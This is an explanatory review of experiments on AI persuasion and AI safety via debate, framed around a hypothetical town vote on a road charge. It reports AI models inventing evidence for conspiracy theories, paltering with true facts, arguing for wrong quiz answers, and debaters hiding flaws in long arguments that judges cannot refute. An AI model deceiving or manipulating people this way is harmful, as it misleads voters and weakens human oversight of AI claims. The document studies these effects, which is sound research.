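Election experiments test real political positions on people, but with one AI advocate at a time. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) assigned an AI to argue for one of two candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, and did the same for the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The American experiment involved 2,306 people in late August and early September 2024 (404 Media, *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*). According to The Star's *Studies* (2025), the AI moved Trump supporters almost 4 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and moved opposing voters in Canada and Poland by up to 10 points.

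Talking with the pro-Harris AI raised the share of participants who said they would vote for Harris by 2.1 percentage points (confidence interval 1.2 to 3.1). The pro-Trump AI raised Trump's share by 1.4 points (0.6 to 2.3). These intervals overlap heavily, so the difference could easily be chance and isn't good evidence that either candidate was easier to argue for.

The Polish figures are no clearer. Support for Rafał Trzaskowski was 9.5 points higher among people who had talked with the AI arguing for him than among those who had talked with the AI arguing for his rival. For Karol Nawrocki, the gap was 6.3 points. When the researchers asked about a runoff between the two, the order reversed, with gaps of 11.4 points for Trzaskowski and 13.3 for Nawrocki. Each gap also combines the effects of both AIs, so none of them measures how persuasive one AI was by itself.

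The accuracy of the two sides' claims differed much more clearly. In the American experiment, the pro-Trump AI's statements scored 22.5 points lower than the pro-Harris AI's on a 100-point accuracy scale. The researchers' fitted trend implies that the gap narrowed from about 35 points in the first reply to about 9 in the fourth, mainly because the pro-Trump AI became more accurate. Under the standard instructions, the AI arguing for the candidate further to the right was also less accurate in Poland, by about 6 points, and in Canada, by about 2.

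An AI did the fact-checking, so a biased checker might have created the gap. To test this, Lin's team compared the checker's ratings of 207 news articles with those of three professional fact-checkers. The checker's ratings correlated at 0.79 with the professionals' average rating, while the professionals' ratings correlated at only 0.62 with one another. The team also showed 80 of the checker's verdicts to a group of 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans, and on average the group agreed with every verdict.

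Other models showed the gap too. The researchers had 12 of them write a first reply to 400 of the participants, and across these models the pro-Trump replies scored about 49 points lower. Nature Asia (2025) quotes a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who warn that AI persuasion can "exploit imbalances in what the models 'know'", even when the models are told to be truthful.

A side with less accurate claims isn't necessarily harder to argue, however. In an experiment by Lin's team on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic substances, the accuracy of the two sides did not detectably differ. Yet compared with control groups, the AI moved strong opponents 14.8 points towards a yes vote and strong supporters only 5.6 points towards a no vote. This suggests that legalisation was easier to argue, but the difference is only borderline statistically significant, and the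 two groups were different people with different starting views. In the presidential experiment, the two sides differed greatly in accuracy but not clearly in votes won.

Neither comparison shows how accuracy itself affects persuasion. In the *Peer Review File*, one referee suggested measuring this by adding or removing false claims. A later series of experiments came close to doing so.

### Does the truth help a lone advocate?

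If true positions are easier to argue, the effect should be obvious with conspiracy theories, most of which are false. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then talked with an AI that argued for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. In the first experiment the average starting belief was 55, so both sides had about the same room to persuade. An AI fact-checker rated 91% of the theories as false.

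The first three experiments all used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief, arguing for (points) | Fall in belief, arguing against (points) | False claims, arguing for | False claims, arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

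In the first two experiments, the instructions permitted lying, and the truth gave no detectable advantage on average. One participant's estimate of the likelihood that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after a conversation in which the standard GPT-4o supplied invented evidence. Participants also rated the AI's arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger than its arguments against them, and said they had learned more new information from the arguments in favour. The study had no control group, but earlier work with the same method had found almost no change in belief after an unrelated conversation.

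In the first experiment, the true side produced large shifts more often than the false side, which the averages don't show. Of the people who heard arguments against their theory, 16% moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. The false side more often produced small shifts, which can still decide a vote.

These results also bear on whether models argue better for positions they favour. GPT-4o presumably did not favour most of these theories, because when told to stay accurate it often ended up arguing against them. Without that instruction, it argued for them as effectively as against them. The advantage that Carro's team reported for favoured positions is therefore absent or too small to matter when the listeners are human and there is no opponent.

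#### The accuracy instruction

Telling the AI to use only accurate arguments cut its effect in favour of conspiracy theories by about two-thirds and left its effect against them roughly unchanged. Part of the drop came from the 14.8% of conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory, often because it began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. In those conversations, belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points. When the model did argue for the theory, it had 64% of the standard version's effect. On a rough calculation, these weaker arguments account for a little more than half of the total drop, and the failures to argue the assigned side account for the rest.

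Costello's team also compared the two sides using only conversations in which the model would have argued whichever side it was assigned. In these conversations, arguments for the theory were about 3 points less persuasive than arguments against it, with a confidence interval from almost 0 to 6. This modest gap is probably the best available estimate of the truth advantage for a lone advocate that has to be accurate.

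It isn't larger partly because accurate statements can still mislead. An advocate can mention suspicious facts and leave out the innocent explanation, a practice known as paltering. In the most accurate quarter of the standard model's conversations in favour of a theory, belief still rose by 11.5 points. A rule against false claims would not stop an advocate against the road charge from citing a real fall in one shop's takings without mentioning that the shop had been closed for repairs.

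#### Newer models

The fourth experiment used four newer models that kept their usual safeguards and were allowed to invent evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly refused to argue for the theories or argued against them, and its listeners ended up believing them less. The other three models persuaded people both toward and away from the theories.

| Model | Rise in belief, arguing for (points) | Fall in belief, arguing against (points) | False claims, arguing for |
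|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |

Claude was about 7 points more persuasive than Gemini when arguing for the theories and about 8 points less persuasive when arguing against them. A formula with one skill number for each model can't represent this reversal. The table also shows no sign that false claims make a model more persuasive, since the model with the lowest share of them had the largest effect in favour of the theories, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

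#### Corrections and public statements

After the conversations in favour of a theory, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them and used another AI conversation to correct its false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its original level. One participant's belief in chemical spraying dropped from 99% to 10%. In the fourth experiment, the effect of arguing *against* a theory persisted after the AI's false claims were corrected. Correction thus reversed the persuasive effect of arguing for false positions but not for true ones, though the conditions were unusually favourable to correction. It came immediately, from researchers who admitted the deception, and nobody defended the original claims.

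People were also more careful in public than in private. Before and after the conversations in the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory and said how likely they would be to post it. Nobody published the posts. After an AI had argued against the theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. After Claude or Grok had argued for the theory, the share who would post in its favour rose by less than 9 points, which could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that people worry about their reputation when they share a doubtful claim. If so, a false case for or against the road charge might win more votes in a secret ballot than in a show of hands, although no experiment has tested this.

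### Quizzes with correct answers

Quiz answers are simply right or wrong, unlike conspiracy theories, which differ in how much evidence there is against them. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people answered ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some took the quiz alone. Others chatted during each question with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person, who was randomly assigned an answer to promote. The human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose that answer. Again, no opposing advocate took part.

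The log-odds below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Condition | Correct answers | Change from working alone (points) | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 70.2% | – | – |
| Claude, promoting the right answer | 82.4% | +12.2 | +0.69 |
| Human, promoting the right answer | 78.0% | +7.8 | +0.41 |
| Claude, promoting the wrong answer | 55.1% | −15.1 | −0.65 |
| Human, promoting the wrong answer | 62.4% | −7.8 | −0.35 |

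Whether arguing for the truth made Claude more persuasive depends on the measure. In percentage points, Claude had a larger effect when it misled people, but people working alone got 70.2% right, so there were far more correct answers to spoil than mistakes to fix. Claude's truthful arguments eliminated 41% of the mistakes, while its deceptive ones spoiled 22% of the correct answers, so truth looks much stronger by that measure. On the log-odds scale, which accounts for the starting point and the limited room at each end, the two effects are almost the same size. Most people still chose the right answer when Claude argued against it, but this reflects what they already knew more than any extra force in true arguments.

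Claude's lead over the human persuaders was also nearly the same on both sides, at about 0.28 for right answers and 0.30 for wrong ones. A single skill number therefore works well for Claude here, unlike in the experiment with the newer models, but it doesn't fit every model. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 raised accuracy from 75.3% to 83.6% when it was truthful and lowered it to 57.8% when it was deceptive, a gain of 0.51 and a loss of 0.80 in log-odds.

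Claude became less persuasive in arguing for wrong answers as the quiz went on. The share of people who followed its advice towards a wrong answer fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, or roughly 14 points between the first question and the last. The share who followed its advice towards a right answer did not decline significantly. Human persuaders showed no decline for either right or wrong answers.

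Liu and colleagues think people learned to distrust the AI after noticing it argue for a wrong answer. They looked at cases where quiz takers stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. People followed Claude's advice 72.6% of the time before such a case and 60.5% afterwards. This comparison is exploratory. The researchers also found that the AI models used more repetitive phrasing than people did, which may have made their tactics easier to recognise.

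An advocate that discusses the road charge with a resident only once would give that resident few chances to notice its errors.

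## Do lay judges find the truth when two equally strong AIs argue?

The people in those experiments heard a false case that nobody answered. In 2018 the AI researchers Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed adding an opponent, as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In their scheme, two AIs argue for opposite answers to a question, a person decides which answer to believe, and training rewards the winner. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that the scheme encourages honesty only if lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

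Suppose Advocate B tells the residents that shops in another city lost a third of their trade after a road charge was introduced. If this is false, Advocate A can produce the real figures, and B will probably do worse than if it had never mentioned shops. A true claim carries much less risk. Training over many debates should therefore steer B away from claims that an opponent can convincingly refute.

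The threat works only if A can carry it out. If A can't find the figures, or explains them badly, the false claim stands, and the residents learn mainly which advocate debates better. The proposal therefore assumes two equally capable debaters. Equal skill also makes the results easier to interpret, because if the correct answer wins more often than the judges' earlier beliefs would predict, the difference is a truth advantage. In the human-judged debates below, the two debaters are either copies of one AI model or people from the same pool.

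### Cases too complicated to refute

Judges may not find the truth even when the two AIs are equally able, if one side has the harder task. The main theoretical objection to debate is that an advocate can make a false case so complicated that an equally able opponent can't find the mistake in the time allowed. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, a name Beth Barnes used in a 2020 post.

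Khan and colleagues note that in the original proposal, the judge has to check only one part of an argument. The honest debater points to the weakest step, and if that step fails, the whole case fails. Suppose B's forecast for the road charge rests on a chain of 100 steps about traffic counts, bus timetables and shopping habits, and each step is 99% likely to be right. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole chain holds is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A can truthfully say that the forecast is probably wrong, but it can't say which step is wrong, and any step it picks will almost certainly look fine when the residents check it.

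The residents also cannot simply trust A's general complaint, because an advocate facing a long but sound argument would have no better reply and would make the same complaint.

Even without a hidden flaw, B can make more claims than A has time to correct. If A takes a minute to correct a claim that B made in ten seconds, most of B's claims could go unanswered. A could respond with its own long list of claims, but then the residents would have to choose between two lists that nobody had examined.

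Theorists have since designed debate formats to limit the problem. But none of the experiments with human judges tests the problem properly. They use questions that a few facts or short quotations can settle, and most limit each turn to roughly 100 to 150 words, which leaves little room for an argument with 100 steps.

### Debates about hidden stories

Debate first worked well with human debaters. Michael's team recruited 19 people at New York University, 12 of them undergraduates on its debate team, to argue about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only a question and two answers. This gap stood in for the gap in knowledge between people and a future AI.

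Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations from the story. The software highlighted genuine quotations, so the judge knew the words were in the story, even if a debater had chosen them misleadingly. One round could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story.

After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. The judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. Before the deduction for extra rounds, a judge who finished with 90% on the correct answer scored −0.15, one with 80% scored −0.32, and one with 20% scored −2.32. This scoring penalized judges for overconfidence and for prolonging a debate that had stopped being informative.

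Judges chose the correct answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, in which one debater argued alone. The debates were about a third shorter. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater with the correct answer had missed a useful argument or piece of evidence, and in 33% the judge had stopped too early. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the researchers found no difference between debate and consultancy.

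The comparison has weaknesses. The team began collecting debates in February 2023 but didn't develop the consultancy condition until June. The judges came from the same group as the debaters, and most had competitive debating experience, so they were not typical lay judges.

A year later, Khan's team made the method work with AI debaters, using the same collection of stories. Both debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, which drafted 16 versions of each argument and used the one an AI rated most persuasive. Judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy, and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. People who can read the stories answer at least 89% of such questions correctly, so debate closed most of the gap between judges with no help and people who had the text.

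Letting judges question the debaters between rounds made no difference to accuracy. The judges' confidence was a useful guide to whether they were right. In debates without questions, they were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those were correct.

These judges were not typical either. They practised on batches of questions for five weeks, and the researchers kept only 21 of the original 30 recruits, choosing them for their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations.

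#### What consultancy measures

Judges were 10 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy in both studies, but part of this gap comes from how consultancy is set up. A consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would be right 50% of the time. The more persuasive the consultant is, the closer accuracy gets to 50%. Consultancy is a fair model of relying on one campaign's advocate, which will argue its side whatever the facts, but not of asking an AI for its honest opinion.

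*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) used the second kind of comparison. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered difficult questions on law, surgery and the invented language Lojban after chatting with GPT-3.5, which could give its own answer. Half also saw a short AI-written argument for each of the two options. This half got 73% right, compared with 69% for the rest. GPT-3.5 alone scored 75%, so people would have done about as well by accepting its answer every time. The researchers saw no clear benefit from the arguments. But neither side could reply to the other, so the experiment left out refutation, the part of debate that is supposed to expose a lie.

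### Judges who already have a view

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject about which many people already have beliefs. From a pool of 650, the researchers selected 34 people with mainstream beliefs about the disease and 34 sceptics to judge claims that experts had already checked against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim over three rounds, citing sources that the researchers had supplied, and the judges could question them. The consultant was also GPT-4o.

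The table shows the share of correct judgments before and after each kind of session.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points both among judges who accept mainstream science and among sceptics. After the sessions, mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and sceptics were 4.7 points more accurate, a difference that could be due to chance. The gaps differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and, if anything, made sceptics more accurate. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, mainstream judges abandoned that answer in 61% of sessions and sceptics in 39%. Perhaps the sceptics were also warier of the AI.

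Debate also left judges with a better sense of how likely they were to be right. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's confidence and the outcome, where 0 is perfect and always answering "50% sure" scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, in which they talked to only one AI. After consultancies, they would have scored better by answering "50% sure" every time.

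The final version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judgments of claims about climate change. It reports that debate led consultancy by 4 to 10 points across COVID-19 and climate. The lead on COVID-19 was 10 points, so the lead on climate was presumably smaller.

### Questions chosen to catch a false belief

In October 2026 Carro and colleagues reported five experiments with 507 people recruited online. They designed questions on little-known science and technology so that a false general belief would lead people to a false answer. One question was about American policy in the 1970s. The correct answer was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false answer was that it paid for exploratory research and then gave up. Someone who thinks that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft is likely to choose the false answer.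 Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each question, each taking three turns of up to 100 words.

Among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen corrected a mistake, while four abandoned a correct answer. If the debates had been as likely to mislead as to correct, a split this lopsided would occur about 0.3% of the time, or 2.8% after adjusting for the many tests the researchers ran. Another 80 people questioned a single AI consultant. Sixteen corrected a mistake, 18 abandoned a correct answer, and accuracy slipped from 51.3% to 48.8%. This group's confidence nevertheless rose by 16 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 10 points after a debate.

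The 16-point gain in accuracy probably overstates what debate does. That group happened to start low, and unusually low first scores tend to be followed by higher ones even if nothing has changed. Two other groups also read a debate before discussing it, and their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points. Pooling all three groups gives a better estimate of about 10 points. Accuracy among the 324 people rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with 58 correcting a mistake and 25 abandoning a correct answer.

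Starting beliefs still mattered after the debate. In the group of 92, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among people who started with the false general belief, and from 61.7% to 70.2% among those who started with the true one. The misinformed people apparently learned more from the debate, but most of them still chose the wrong answer. Each subgroup had fewer than 50 people, and neither gain is statistically significant on its own.

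#### Voting and discussion

The result of a vote matters more to a town than each resident's accuracy. To see what voting would add, Carro's team took people who had read the same debate, sorted them into 72 groups of three after they had answered separately, and combined the three answers in each group. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When the researchers weighted each vote by the voter's confidence, so that one person who was 90% sure could outvote two who were 40% sure, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. The 65.3% was the highest accuracy in the human experiments, but it was only two groups better than simple majority voting, with 47 of the 72 groups right instead of 45.

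Most of the improvement came from the debate. If three people are each right with probability p and judge independently, their majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For p = 0.586, the pooled accuracy after a debate, this gives a majority accuracy of 63%, close to the 62.5% the researchers observed. Voting therefore adds about 4 points. It lowers accuracy when p is below 50%, so for p = 0.485, the pooled accuracy before the debate, the majority would be right slightly less often than an individual judge.

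When each voter is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, the majority in a large vote can be almost certain to be right. A town can't count on this, because that likelihood varies from one question to the next. In the groups where most members started with the false general belief, the majority was right only 41.7% of the time even after the debate. On a question like that, adding more voters makes the wrong result more certain.

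Discussion didn't help people judge more accurately. After reading a debate, 127 people talked it over online in small groups for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Another 105 people each held a discussion with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Their accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. People did become more confident. In the human groups, the average confidence of those who had started with the false general belief rose from 62.8 to 68.2, while their accuracy stayed at 48%. A few minutes of typing with strangers is a weak test of public deliberation, and neighbours who knew the streets in question would have more to tell one another.

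### Why accuracy differs so much

People were right after a debate 88% of the time in one study and 58% in another. The judges' baseline accuracy also differed, so the table gives their gains in log-odds, calculated from the published percentages.

| Study | What judges could rely on | Without or before debate | After debate | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Verified quotations | About 50% | 84% | +1.7 |
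| Khan and colleagues | Verified quotations | 60% | 88% | +1.6 |
| Rahman and colleagues, COVID-19 | Sources cited by the AI | 63.2% | 70.1% | +0.3 |
| Carro and colleagues, three groups pooled | The debaters' word | 48.5% | 58.6% | +0.4 |

Debate gave the correct answer an advantage equivalent to about 280 Elo points in the story experiments and 55 to 70 points in the other two. An advocate rated 70 points above a rival wins 60% of the time, so a fairly modest difference in skill might cancel the truth advantage on real-world questions.

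Verified quotations are probably a large part of the explanation. Khan's team warns that without them a debater could invent a different story in which its answer is correct, and the judge would have no way of finding out. In a test with AI judges, accuracy fell when the researchers removed the quotations and rose when they removed the arguments and left only the quotations. Carro's judges had no verified quotations. In the debate about supersonic flight, one debater mentioned that the Concorde airliner entered commercial service in 1976. In the same round the other debater, which had not yet seen that argument, denied that reliable supersonic passenger aircraft existed: "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A judge who had never heard of Concorde had to decide which debater to believe.

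The judges in the story experiments also knew nothing about the story, so almost everything they read was new and useful. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies missing information, and less when it has to change an existing belief. They suggest this is why AI judges benefited in Khan's study but mostly not in their own, and the same may well be true of people. Rahman's results only partly fit this explanation, because mainstream and sceptical judges gained equally, though both groups gained much less than the story judges.

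The judges also differed. Khan's had weeks of practice and Michael's were mostly debaters, while Carro's each read one debate. Nobody has varied these features one at a time with human judges, so we can't tell how much each contributes. A meeting on the road charge would more closely resemble the later studies, with untrained residents who already have opinions and can't check what they hear. Its accuracy on factual questions would probably be closer to theirs too, unless the organisers gave both advocates the same documents and marked which quotations were genuine.

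AI judges are a poor substitute for people in this research. In Khan's experiments, AI judges were right 76% of the time after a debate, compared with 88% for people. Carro's team tested five commercial models as judges without giving them any beliefs in advance, and only GPT-5.2 became significantly more accurate after reading a debate. In *When does debate help a weak judge*, which used AI judges for problems in code, logic and mathematics, rebuttals added nothing to the opening speeches.

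Khan's team found that AI judges became more accurate when both debaters were more persuasive, and less accurate when a lone consultant was. Michael's study gives this some support with human judges, since debate worked better and consultancy worse when skilled people argued instead of GPT-4. If this holds generally, stronger AI would make public debate more informative as long as both sides had it.

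### Votes on values

All of these experiments needed questions with correct answers. Carro and colleagues point out that the topics people hold the strongest views on, such as politically polarised ones, often have no correct answer. Researchers could still measure whether a debate changed people's opinions on these topics, but a change wouldn't show that their judgment had improved.

The experiments are relevant only to the factual part of the road charge dispute. Residents are somewhat more likely to get the facts right after hearing two equal advocates than after hearing one that may be arguing for a falsehood. The town could check this by asking residents a few factual questions before and after the meeting.

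The residents' vote on the road charge is harder to assess. In Khan's experiment, a 50–50 split among the judges would have meant that the debate had not helped them. The same split among the residents might only reflect their different priorities. A 70–30 vote would be no better evidence that the debate had worked.

Refutation also helps judges less when the dispute is about values. In a test with a known answer, one debater has to defend a false claim, which the other can expose. In the road-charge debate, both advocates could tell only the truth, one describing children with asthma and the other night-shift workers who have no bus home. The result might then depend on which advocate described its people more vividly, and no measure of the judges' accuracy would detect this.

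## What happens when one advocate is stronger than the other?

No published experiment appears to have tested a stronger AI advocate against a deliberately weaker one before the same lay judges. The evidence on how residents would vote after hearing a strong case for the road charge and a weak case against it is therefore indirect, and comes from experiments that resemble this situation in different ways.

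When researchers match models of unequal strength against each other, they usually use AI judges. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025) describes a debate tournament among four models of different strength, run once with each of seven AI judges. Six of the judges ranked the debaters in the same order. The seventh and weakest judge could hardly tell them apart, apparently because it could not handle such long texts. A difference in skill may therefore affect judges less when they lose track of the argument, though nobody knows how far this applies to people.

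*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) reports on 60 debates between different models. Human judges are expensive, and the researchers decided that having several people judge each debate was impractical. They tried an AI jury instead, but left its verdicts out of their main findings because they had no human verdicts to check them against.

### When one side has a rhetorical advantage

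The closest experiment with lay judges comes from Brown University. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, October 2026) reports on debates about four short detective stories. In each debate, one AI accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The 369 participants, who had not read the story, each read one debate of six speeches and chose a suspect. They earned an extra $0.50 for choosing the culprit.

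In some debates both sides argued plainly. In the others, one side used one of four rhetorical styles: extra length, professional-sounding jargon, fallacious reasoning, or anchoring, which means building the argument around the facts the audience heard first. Both sides worked from the same story and were told not to invent anything. The experiment therefore tests only unequal rhetoric, which is one part of an advocate's skill.

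Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the side with the style, with a confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The style helped whether or not the side using it was right. Based on the published counts, the side accusing the real culprit won about 60% of the verdicts when it had the style and about 43% when its opponent did.

The results for single styles are inconclusive. The estimates run from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but only about 75 people judged each style, and every confidence interval includes zero. For length, the interval runs from −0.8 to 22.3. These results are not good evidence that one style works better than another.

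The 8.6-point estimate also probably overstates the effect of a typical long-winded or jargon-filled argument, because the researchers screened the debates for effectiveness before recruiting anyone. They showed each debate to six AI models and kept it only if the style switched at least one model's decision to the side using it, compared with the plain version, and switched none away. They regenerated the debates that failed. A campaign with money could screen its speeches in the same way before a public meeting, so the estimate may be a better guide to a well-prepared advocate than to an average one.

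The opponent was also at a disadvantage because its speeches were identical to those in the plain version and never addressed what the other side had changed. A live opponent could have told the judges that the jargon added nothing.

The plain debates make this result harder to interpret. The side that spoke first won 71% of the verdicts when both sides argued plainly, 67% when it had the style, and 50% when the second speaker had it. The 8.6 points are therefore an average of a large gain for second speakers and no gain for first speakers. Only 72 people judged the plain debates, so the 71% has a margin of error of about 10 points, and the difference between first and second speakers' gains may be partly chance.

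The researchers also report that speaking order had a larger effect than style. Judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the plain debates, the figures were 75% and 32%. However, the culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of the stories and always spoke second in the other two. The results would look the same if the two stories in which it spoke first were easier to solve.

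Overall, the judges were right only a little more than half the time, whether or not a debater used a rhetorical style, so arguing for the correct answer gave a debater almost no advantage. The study shows that rhetoric can tip an otherwise nearly even debate, but it does not show whether rhetoric can defeat a case that most judges would have recognised as correct.

### AI systems against experienced debaters

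Debates between an AI and a person also pit unequal advocates against each other, although nobody chooses the size of the gap. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) entered Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 100 debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Each debate had six turns, and five raters who did not know the debaters' identities picked a winner and scored both sides on 11 qualities.

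Llama won 51.2% of the time, equivalent to a lead of about 8 Elo points over its opponents, and ranked 6th of the 21 debaters on average score. The margin of error would be more than 4 percentage points even if all 500 verdicts were independent, so Llama and its average opponent were about level.

Raters generally scored Llama higher than the humans on clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same on most measures of substance, including evidence and how convincing it was. Better presentation evidently didn't bring many extra wins. This is hard to reconcile with the Brown result, unless the screening there explains much of the difference.

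The raters' own views tended to move towards the side they picked as the winner, whether AI or human. Winning was therefore associated with some persuasion, although people may also pick as the winner whichever side they have come to agree with.

Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and newer models are more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2026 that AI was more persuasive than elite debaters, but in conversations where neither had an opponent. It is unknown whether AI would still be more persuasive if the two debated each other directly.

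#### Project Debater

An advocate can inform an audience better than its rival and still lose the vote, as IBM's Project Debater did in February 2019. The system, which predates today's chatbots, assembled its speeches from about 400 million newspaper articles and a library of general arguments. It argued before a live audience in San Francisco that the government should subsidise preschools. Its opponent was Harish Natarajan, a finalist at the 2016 world debating championships, and both had 15 minutes to prepare.

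Before the debate, 79% of the audience supported subsidies and 13% opposed them. Afterwards, 62% supported them and 30% opposed them, according to The Jakarta Post's *IBM says AI debate loss is still a win* (2019). Natarajan, who argued against subsidies, had gained 17 points and won. Yet more than half of the audience said the AI had enriched their knowledge of the subject, and only about 20% said so of Natarajan (VentureBeat, 2019). Noam Slonim, who helped lead the project, told Amer in *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too* that audiences had rated the system more informative than its human opponent in almost all its debates.

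In Hackenburg's one-to-one conversations, the version of the AI that taught people more also persuaded them more. In a debate, people could learn a lot from an AI and still not be persuaded, because its opponent may accept the facts and dispute the conclusion. For example, when Project Debater cited research on the benefits of preschool, Natarajan replied that the money for subsidizing it could do more for disadvantaged people elsewhere, and that the subsidy was a handout to the middle class.

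The vote is also a poor measure of which debater was better. Slonim, Bilu and colleagues (2021) point out in *An autonomous debating system* that the AI could win over at most the 21% of the audience who didn't already support subsidies, while Natarajan could win over 87%. If the two were equally persuasive and each converted a quarter of the people not already on their side, the AI's side would lose about 20 of every 100 audience members and gain about 5. The final vote would then be about 64 to 32, close to the real result of 62 to 30.

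Two equally skilled debaters could therefore have produced nearly the same swing. Natarajan may still have been the better debater, but the published totals don't show how many people switched in each direction, and he and his opponent never swapped sides. Similarly, if a town declared the winner by the change in votes, a residents' group defending a popular road charge could argue as well as its opponent and still lose.

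### Persuasion as a contest

With so little direct evidence, theory has to do more of the work. Economists often model a dispute as a contest, in which each side's chance of winning depends on its share of the total effort. A common formula, which goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock, is:

Probability that A wins = a × x / (a × x + b × y)

Here x and y are the amounts of effort the two sides put in, such as money, research or speaking time, and a and b measure how much each unit of effort achieves. Stergios Skaperdas and Samarth Vaidya applied models of this kind to persuasion in *Persuasion as a Contest* (2012). They showed that when an audience draws inferences from the evidence both sides produce, its decision depends on the truth, its own biases and the resources each side spends.

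The odds that A wins are (a/b) × (x/y). Suppose the road charge would work, so each unit of effort achieves twice as much for A as for B. With equal effort, A has odds of 2 to 1. If B puts in twice as much effort as A, the odds are even, because the extra effort cancels the advantage A gets from the merits of the charge. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition and gives the same kind of skill-plus-side formula that separates a debater's skill from the ease of the position. Elo ratings therefore use the same contest model in different units, with odds of 2 to 1 equal to a gap of about 120 points.

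The models also predict that two sides will spend the same amount if they value winning equally and pay the same for each unit of effort, even when one has the better case. The odds then depend on the truth. But if B can produce arguments at half the cost, it will produce twice as many as the other side and double its odds. The same happens if B's supporters have twice as much at stake. A delivery company that would pay the charge on every van has more reason to buy a strong advocate than a resident who would breathe slightly cleaner air.

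Nothing in such a contest corrects for unequal skill, so the better advocate sways the vote more with the same effort. The Brown experiment is consistent with this, since rhetoric shifted verdicts even though the underlying story stayed the same.

However, in Tullock's formula, each side's effort only strengthens its own case, while a good rebuttal also weakens the other side's. Hackenburg's unrestricted AI made about three times as many factual claims as the slowed-down version. If effort were measured by the number of claims, the formula would give the unrestricted AI odds of about 3 to 1 against the slower one. But the slower one might do much better than that by using several of its claims to expose errors in the longer list.

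### Could sceptical residents correct for the gap?

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). Advocates in their model can hide information but can't lie, because the audience can check whatever they disclose. A sufficiently sceptical audience can then learn everything it needs from a single advocate.

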